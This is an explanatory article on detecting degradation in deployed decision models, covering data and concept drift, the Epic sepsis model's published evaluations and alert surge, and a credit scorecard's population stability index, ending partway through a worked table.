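# Detecting when a deployed decision model has got worse, and showing that someone is watching

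## How a deployed model gets worse without an error message

Lenders, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a nurse should see first, and which claim needs a second reading. A team trains such a model on past cases, tests it, and then deploys it, or puts it into daily use. The model often stays fixed from then on, while the people and records it scores keep changing. Degradation is a fall in how well a deployed model does its job, whatever the cause. Monitoring means noticing that fall and responding to it.

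A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within twelve months. A rule refuses anyone at 10 percent or above, and a loan officer hears appeals. The model, rule and officer together form the decision system. In the first year, the probabilities for 1,000 accepted borrowers average 5 percent, and 50 of them default. Two years later, the average for another 1,000 accepted borrowers is still 5 percent, but 90 default. During that time, no server crashes, every answer comes on time, and every score is a valid number between 0 and 1. The software raises no error because it can still carry out every instruction.

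### What "worse" means, and when anyone can know it

A prediction's outcome is the true answer that someone later checks it against (called the "label" or "ground truth" in machine-learning papers). Outcome delay is the time between making the prediction and learning the outcome. The lender's outcome delay is twelve months, so it will have granted another year of loans before it has complete evidence on the first batch.

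The delay before a decision's true outcome is known varies greatly by field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts it at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical predictions. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 30 to 180 days for fraud. The two fraud figures probably measure different delays. A bank can assume a payment was genuine if nobody has complained after a few days, but a disputed payment takes months to settle.

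Once outcomes are known, different ways of scoring a model can give conflicting results. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so an event given a 20 percent probability should occur in about 20 percent of such cases. The simplest check divides the number of observed events by the number expected. The lender expected 50 defaults in both years, so the ratio went from 1.0 to 1.8.

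AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 50 defaulters and 950 people who repaid, there are 47,500 ways to pair a defaulter with someone who repaid. If the model scores the defaulter higher in 38,000 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.80.

Sensitivity is the share of actual positive cases that score above the cut-off for acting, so it depends on where the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sets that cut-off. If 100 patients deteriorate and the model flagged 60 of them, sensitivity is 60 percent.

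A model can become useless for decisions while its AUC stays high. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, and doctors often use a cut-off of 10 percent for advanced surgery. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But no patient could then score above 1 percent, so every woman with cancer would fall below the cut-off for advanced surgery and sensitivity would be zero.

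### Five causes

A model learns how inputs X (income, debts, length of credit history) go together with an outcome y (default or not). Statisticians write the frequency of each combination as P(X, y) and split it in two:

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

The first factor is how common each kind of applicant is. The second is the chance of default for an applicant of that kind.

Data drift is a change in the first factor, P(X). For example, the lender starts advertising to students, and many more applicants have no credit history. This may or may not hurt accuracy. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a model that relies on income and slowly fails as wages rise across the economy. But a model that had learned the right risk for every income would stay accurate. The model fails if its training data had too few high earners, or if a given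 income no longer indicates the same risk, which means the second factor has changed too.

A change in the second factor, P(y | X), is concept drift. For example, after interest rates jump, borrowers with the same income and debts default more often than before. The effect can be large. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* tested models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. Models trained on basic features from before a period of staffing changes scored an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 on later calls, which is worse than random ranking. Adding operational data raised the AUC of one of these older models to 0.715, which suggests that missing information caused part of the problem.

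Usage of these terms varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X, y), including a change in the inputs alone. A dashboard may therefore report "drift" when the change has done no harm.

The outcome itself can also become more or less common. Suppose a recession raises the default rate from 5 to 9 percent, but the application data for defaulters and for repayers look the same as before. Every applicant's odds of default then rise by a factor of about 1.9. An applicant to whom the model gives a 10 percent chance of default now has about a 17 percent chance. The order of applicants is unchanged, so AUC stays the same even though the model is no longer well calibrated.

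*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found, in a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020, that a model's ranking of patients by risk held up on later patients, but it predicted too many deaths in the final quintile. The study calls this level drift, and re-estimating the baseline risk corrects it. In structural drift, the weights on individual factors become wrong and someone has to rebuild the model. In the registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient factors and death did differ between eras, but the changes partly cancelled out in the model.

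A model can get worse because its data feed has broken, even if the world has not changed. If a supplier switches a field from monthly to annual income, for example, every applicant appears to earn twelve times as much. A similar fault affected credit scores at Equifax, a US credit reporting company. The *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal authority for consumer finance, traces the fault to a code change on 17 March 2022. The new code used a fixed date instead of the current one for some of the scoring models' inputs, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a card. The scoring formulas ran normally on wrong inputs until 8 April. By Equifax's analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

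Finally, people use a model for a job it was not built for. The lender trained its model on car loans, and a new manager applies it to small businesses. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls this setting drift and distinguishes it from drift over time. Setting drift can be present on a model's first day in a new hospital, so comparing this month with last month will not reveal it.

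### How often models decline

An early attempt to count produced a striking number. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, reported decline in 91 percent of the combinations of model and dataset they tried. They took four standard types of model and 32 datasets, which makes 128 pairs, and simulated deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, then tested it on data from a later date. The measure was relative error:

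relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) ÷ (mean squared error at training time)

A value of 1 means no change and 2 means that the error has doubled.

This work matters as history, and some of its findings are more useful than its headline result. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then abruptly broke down, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Some models performed steadily even though their inputs drifted. Others kept a reasonable median error while the spread between their best and worst results widened, which a monthly chart of averages would not show.

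The 91 percent is not a rate for deployed systems. The simulated models were never retrained, whereas many organisations retrain theirs. All of them predicted quantities, such as a flight delay or a closing share price, not yes-or-no outcomes like default. Fifteen of the 32 datasets were US airports and eleven were shares from one stock index, so most of the sample comes from two groups whose members tend to move together. Vela and colleagues also give no cut-off for how much extra error counted as degradation. They may have lowered the figure by keeping only data without abrupt changes in the target and only models that started out well. The figure describes 128 chosen pairs of model and dataset, and there is no good way to convert it into the odds that a particular credit score will degrade.

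Later results vary enough to make any single rate of decline look doubtful. In *Drift Happens* (2026), the performance of five classifiers that sort papers from the arXiv preprint server fell by only 2.5 to 2.8 percent over time. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of computer load on 16 series and did not find gradual decline in all of them; some had sudden bad weeks and recovered. But in *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier of questions on the Stack Exchange forums went 52 weeks without retraining, and its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Retraining every quarter recovered most of the loss.

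### From signal to record, and three ways to fail

If nobody can know in advance whether a model will decline, someone has to watch it. That takes more than a chart. For the invented lender the full chain would be:

- a signal, meaning a number computed on a schedule, such as observed defaults divided by expected defaults;
- a threshold, the value at which the number counts as a warning, perhaps 1.3;
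- an alarm, a message that reaches a particular person when the signal crosses the threshold;
- a person with authority to suspend the model or change the rule without asking three committees;
- an action, such as correcting the probabilities, retraining, or sending applications to loan officers for a while;
- an alarm record, a log of what the alert said, who examined it, when, what they concluded and what they did.

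*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that lists the steps of monitoring as define, measure, assess, act and control. The list only implies that a person carries out these steps. A record of the monitoring matters because it lets an outsider, such as a bank regulator, check afterwards that somebody was paying attention.

A low threshold gives the lender false alarms (alerts raised when performance has not become worse), but raising it lets real decline go on for longer before anyone is alerted.

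The simplest failure is having no monitoring at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 79 percent of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 reported monitoring it after launch. These figures are compatible because the first covers makers' plans and the second covers what users say they do. However, ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office behind the hospital survey, found that fewer hospitals monitored all or most of their models.

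Another organisation may have a monitor that measures the wrong thing. Standard software monitoring tracks error rates, response times and whether the service is up. The lender's model would have passed all of these checks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about systems built on language models, and classes 53 percent of the verifiable public incidents it examined as silent. The collection cannot include failures that nobody noticed, so this figure is weak evidence of how common silent failure is overall.

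Monitoring the inputs is more informative but can still mislead. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier with 22 inputs and set an alert on changes in each. Alerts went off before any drift had begun, as chance alone would produce with so many inputs, and they did not track the size of the real drift. An alarm based on true outcomes went off soon after decline began when outcomes arrived immediately, but it never went off during the simulation when they arrived a month late. This is partly because the simulated period was hardly longer than a month, but a monitor that depends on outcomes cannot detect a decline until those outcomes arrive.

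The third failure is a warning that nobody acts on. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, flooded the market with orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an internal system had emailed a group of staff 97 automated messages identifying an error before trading opened. Nobody acted on them that day. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so no one had the job of responding to them. The software was ordinary trading code, not a model trained on data, and it did its damage within a day. When a credit-scoring model gets worse slowly, staff have more time to respond but much less reason to hurry.

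### What practitioners told NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, asked practitioners what stops them from monitoring well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, combines a review of 87 papers with three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal experts, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people. (That adds up to 216, although the document gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The document is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. It is mainly about generative AI, which writes text or makes images, but Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to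 other machine learning.

They divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

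The lender had operational monitoring and lacked functionality monitoring. The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, but this distinction is worth keeping.

Participants were still asking a basic question about drift, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" They lacked good outcome data to compare predictions with. They also wanted agreed baselines, and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Both gaps weaken monitoring before anyone has to respond to an alarm. One attendee found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

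Participants repeatedly raised money and staffing. Comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially if a person has to check results, and qualified people are hard to hire. An organisation without them may monitor the wrong quantities and be falsely reassured. Incentives are also poor, because customers may not pay extra for monitoring, competition rewards fast releases, and firms that report their own incidents disclose information that can hurt them. More procedure does not always lead to more monitoring, and some participants complained that internal approvals can delay a field study for months.

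Who should monitor remained an open question. Developers, deployers and outside evaluators each see only part of a system, and participants also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" In the hospital survey, three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. That could mean that several groups check each model, or that each group assumes another is dealing with an alert when it arrives.

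## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, an article from the health news outlet STAT. Early treatment saves lives, but early sepsis is hard to tell apart from other illnesses. In the late 2010s, hundreds of American hospitals switched on Epic Systems' model to warn staff which patients were about to develop sepsis. Hospitals usually know within days or weeks whether a patient had sepsis, so waiting for outcomes was never the main obstacle to checking the model.

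### What Epic built and how it spread

The Wisconsin company Epic makes the electronic health record used by 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems. Its software scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing clinical AI at the university's hospitals, describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

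The formula is a penalised logistic regression. It adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit quirks of its training data. The inputs include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication, including antibiotics. If the score reaches a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

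Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. A hospital with Epic's record system could add the model easily, and Epic does not charge for it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a STAT investigation from July 2021, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive models. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. Epic replied that the programme requires a sepsis model but accepts one from another vendor or one the hospital has built.

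*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. One of the team worked for Epic. The model scored an AUC of 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. But it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. In many cases, doctors would already have been looking into possible sepsis before the alert.

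### The test at Michigan

Singh and colleagues published a much larger test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent. The team applied the threshold of 6 to the scores these patients had received before sepsis began.

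The AUC was 0.63. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. Only 843 of those patients developed sepsis, so about 12 percent of alerts were correct, and staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 percent.

The team also asked whether the alerts would have added anything to ordinary care. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway, either before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60 percent of the patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics. The other 680 or so missed patients got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. If staff had re-examined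 patients at every high score, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives two reasons why Epic's own figure was so much higher. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. "In essence, they developed the model to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians," Singh said. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

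### Poor from the start, or worse later?

The Michigan result is not good evidence that the Epic model decayed, though people often cite the model as an example of decay. The result is one AUC for one period, before COVID-19, and there is no earlier Michigan figure to compare it with. Performance may have declined somewhat between 2015 and 2018, but the way each team defined and timed sepsis probably explains much more of the gap. A later Michigan study got an AUC of 0.87 or 0.62 from the same set of stays, depending on which scores it counted.

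Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis and other serious illnesses were more common. A hospital with many such patients would have had a weak model from the first day of use.

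There is some evidence of later decline. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* mentions a STAT analysis in which the algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives a worked example of decline in a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 with sepsis, that model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it used to. A nurse would not notice one extra missed case in 100 patients, but might notice the extra false alarms, though perhaps only as a busier month.

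A model can also get worse without changing how it ranks patients, as in the Polish intensive-care registry. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the same pattern in seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. Alerts depend on a fixed cut-off, so this drift changes how many are sent even when the AUC stays the same.

### The alert surge of 2020

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting far too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked whether the data supported the nurses' reports. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, applied a threshold of 6 with at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19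 case.

| Week, by days since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the week three weeks before the first case and the week three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise in the last column. Even if the absent patients had never set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day spread over the 6,634 remaining patients would come to only 14 percent.

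In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues attribute the surge to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. COVID-19 causes fever without bacterial sepsis, so the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis differed from that in the training data. Finlayson and colleagues say that the alerts were spurious and that Michigan's governing committee took the model out of use. The letter's eight signatories include Singh, the committee's chair, and Suchi Saria, who lists an affiliation with Bayesian Health, a company with a competing sepsis product.

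Their explanation is plausible, but the 24-hospital study does not prove it, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Later work cited by researchers at Michigan found that the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite the large difference in alerts. The ranking may have survived while the fixed threshold became unworkable. Switching off the alerts was reasonable either way, since even correct alerts are disruptive when staff cannot respond to them. (Whether people stop responding to frequent alarms is a question for a later section.)

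### Which count, and who looks at it

The share of inpatients with an alert is easy to calculate because it requires only a list of alerts and a list of occupied beds, not patient outcomes. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, it stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 percent across the 24 hospitals. A rule that called for a review above 10 percent would have triggered one at the end of the second week of COVID-19, and a rule set at 12 percent would have done so at the end of the third. The raw number of alerts was less useful. It barely changed in the second week because the number of inpatients was falling.

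Michigan's nurses therefore reported the problem almost as quickly as a weekly count would have revealed it. A daily count might have been faster still, but a single hospital's figures fluctuate, especially in a small hospital, and a tight limit would cause false alarms. The stronger reason for counting is that it does not depend on tired staff finding time to complain.

Nobody could have found the weakness that the Michigan team found in the 2018–2019 data from this count, because a bad model can send the same number of bad alerts every week. To find it, someone has to check how many of the patients with alerts last month went on to have sepsis, and how many of the alerts came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics or a lactate test. Michigan could have reported on one page that about 12 percent of the patients with alerts went on to have sepsis and that not many of the alerts came before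 a doctor had ordered either.

A nurse sees only one ward, so somebody with access to the whole hospital's data has to monitor the model. Finlayson and colleagues give this job to a governance committee, which monitors accuracy, calibration and the mix of patients, and tracks software changes that could alter the model's inputs. Doctors and nurses report alerts that clash with their judgement, and the committee should then tell them that it has noted the concern and what it did about it. Michigan already had such a committee, with the power to turn the alerts off, but it had no automatic trigger.

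Some hospitals track responses to their sepsis alerts. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, describes one that records how often alerts fire in each location and how many get a response within 30 minutes. The person interviewed put the response rate at 50 to 60 percent. That rate is a good measure of whether staff act on alerts, but not of whether the alerts are correct.

### How treatment hides a model's performance

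Checking alerts against outcomes can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. The warning may lead to early treatment that prevents the predicted sepsis, and the patient's record then shows a high score and no sepsis.

Suppose a model flags 20 of 100 patients. Without early treatment, 10 of these 20 would develop sepsis, and so would 5 of the other 80. Now suppose staff treat every flagged patient, and treatment prevents half of the cases.

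| | Nobody sees the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sepsis | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged, no sepsis | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, sepsis | 5 | 5 |
| Not flagged, no sepsis | 75 | 75 |
| Alerts that look correct | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| AUC (ties count as half) | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The model is the same in both columns. In the second, it has prevented sepsis in five patients, but every measure of its accuracy has fallen. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch it off. If the hospital instead retrained the model on these records, the new version would learn to classify patients like those five as safe.

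*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this effect for a published model with an original AUC of 0.86, varying how often an alert leads to treatment and how often the treatment works. The paper also describes harder situations. For example, some patients would have had the treatment without the model, and unflagged patients may start to receive it because standards of care have changed or the hospital has brought in another tool. A simple before-and-after comparison then mixes these changes.

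This effect of alerts cannot explain the poor result at Michigan, because the 2021 study left out stays in which live alerts could have reached staff. But doctors were still treating patients on their own judgement, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been patients in whom early antibiotics prevented sepsis.

### Scores that follow the doctor

Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Antibiotics were one of the Epic model's inputs, so the score could rise after a doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered them. A test covering the whole hospital stay would count that rise as a successful prediction.

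*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model's accuracy depended on which scores were counted. It calculated accuracy three times for 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The first calculation used every score up to discharge, and the second used only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The third used only scores from before the first sign that a doctor was already acting, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

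| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught per 100 with sepsis | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79 | 16% |
| Before the sepsis definition was met | 0.62 | 38 | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20 | 5% |

About 5 percent of the stays involved sepsis, so an alert that is right 5 percent of the time is no better than picking patients at random. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition.

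The Epic model's AUC fell partly because less information about the patient is available earlier in a stay, which would make the task harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's drop was larger, at 0.15 compared with 0.09, which supports the idea that it relied on doctors' behaviour. But more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened without that reliance.

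A model that depends on doctors' orders could also do harm when doctors don't suspect a problem. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes this risk, which it calls theoretical. A patient could get a low score because nobody has ordered tests, and the doctor could then take the low score as reassurance that none are needed.

### Withheld alerts and causal adjustment

The cleanest remedy is to run the model silently before launch, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this whenever a hospital introduces a model in a new clinical setting. The ethical concern is fairly small because clinicians were not getting alerts about these patients before either. Still, if the model is good, some patients will come to harm after it has produced a warning that nobody sees, so the hospital should decide in advance how long the silent run may last.

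Checking whether the model has got worse is harder once staff rely on its alerts. The hospital could withhold a random sample of alerts and count how many of those patients develop sepsis. In the example with 100 patients, half of the flagged patients would develop sepsis if untreated. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would require withholding about 384 alerts. About 192 of those patients would develop sepsis, including 96 whose cases an alert would have prevented, and few ethics boards would accept that.

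Withholding alerts would do much less harm with a model like the one at Michigan. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays there, less than 3 percent, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. If 384 alerts had been withheld, about ten of these patients would have missed a warning that might have helped. But a hospital does not know which kind of model it has until it has done the test.

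Causal adjustment withholds nothing and instead uses the fact that staff do not act on every alert. Suppose they treat 10 of the 20 flagged patients and are too busy to reach the other 10. If the two groups are alike, 5 of the untreated patients will develop sepsis, and the hospital recovers the true figure of 50 percent. But staff will probably treat the sickest patients first, which leaves a healthier group untreated and makes the model look worse than it is. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to the untreated patients who most resemble the treated ones in age, vital signs and test results, but they cannot adjust for something a nurse saw at the bedside and never wrote down. The method adds no risk for patients, but it assumes that the records capture every relevant difference between the groups, which the data cannot confirm.

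The opposite error is simpler to fix. Evaluators can ignore every score after the first sign of treatment, as Kamran and colleagues did.

### Epic's replies and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the study's set-up hypothetical and said it left out the tuning hospitals do before launch. Epic argued that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

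The point about the 183 patients is fair, though finding each of them would have taken about 38 alerts. The argument about the threshold is weaker. The threshold of six was within the range Epic recommended. The model missed two-thirds of cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC.

Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review that deaths from sepsis fell by 22 percent at Prisma Health, a system in South Carolina, and by 7 percent at Yale. Healthcare Innovation gives the Prisma figure as 4 percent. The two Prisma figures could both be right if deaths fell from about 18 to 14 percent of sepsis patients, which is a drop of 4 percentage points, or 22 percent. Results like these matter more than an AUC, because a mediocre model can still help if it makes a hospital take sepsis seriously. But a fall in deaths after a launch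 doesn't show that the model caused it, because the hospital may have made other changes at the same time.

Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that customers received it in August 2022. The new model combines many small decision trees and uses the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Epic also changed its advice to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

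The second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, after each had tuned it on local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to flag sepsis before doctors suspect it.

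False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case in the following 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, and 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan occurred under those conditions.

Live alerts may have made these results look better than they should. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help to create the label that counts it as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the change and that silent testing of both versions was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Michigan was one of those hospitals, so it had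 turned the original model's alerts back on at some point after 2020.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided that problem. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston in 2024, while the second version was running silently and without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only the peak score from each stay, in line with the four-system study. They then judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later, correct one.

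### How many hospitals test for themselves

In the four-system study, the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If the two swapped thresholds, Emory would get far too many alerts and Michigan would miss far too many patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which covers several of Epic's models, similarly concludes that accuracy in real use was lower than Epic had reported and varied widely, so hospitals need to test the models locally.

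Wong and colleagues state that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, citing a national survey by Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025. Some of the 79 percent of hospitals that reported monitoring in the 2024 federal survey may also count alerts without ever comparing them with outcomes.

Some hospitals told STAT in 2021 that refining Epic's model had taken at least a year, but that patients had benefited once it was done. According to figures Epic gave to Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

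## A credit score whose outcomes arrive a year late

Hospitals learn within weeks which patients had sepsis, but the invented lender from the first section has to wait a year to learn who defaulted. Until then, it relies on checks that use information that arrives sooner. This section follows its scorecard through one year to show what these checks catch and what they miss.

A scorecard is a model that gives an applicant points for each attribute, such as income or number of credit cards, and turns the total into a probability of default. Default usually means three missed payments within 12 months (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). The lender still refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 10 percent or more, and it now makes 1,000 loans a month. When it built the scorecard, it sorted the borrowers it would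 accept into five bands of equal size.

| Band | Share of borrowers | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 7% |
| E | 20% | 9% |

The average is 5 percent, so the lender expects 50 defaults from each month's loans.

### What the lender can check early

Data quality is quickest to check. Naveed and colleagues list missing values, wrong formats and corrupted data among the faults that damage predictions, and a lender can count all of these the day an application arrives. Some faults are harder to spot because every value looks valid. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new credit company then enters the market and looks up the whole population for its advertising. Everyone gains an enquiry and some people move into the high-risk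 group, although nobody has become more likely to default.

Overrides, where a loan officer sets aside the model's output, are also visible at once. If officers normally reverse 4 percent of refusals and the figure rises to 9 percent, they may have noticed something wrong with the model, or they may be under pressure to sell more loans. The lender can't tell which from the rate alone, so it needs to record the reasons for overrides.

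At the end of each month, the lender can compare the mix of borrowers with the original five bands. After three months, it knows who missed an early payment. It must wait twelve months to complete a back-test, which compares predicted default rates with actual ones, and to measure how well the scorecard ranked those borrowers.

### March: the borrowers change

In March the lender joins a price-comparison website, which brings in riskier customers. The bands now hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent of borrowers. The usual measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI):

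PSI = sum over all bands of (current share − original share) × ln(current share ÷ original share)

| Band | Original | March | Difference | ln(March ÷ original) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
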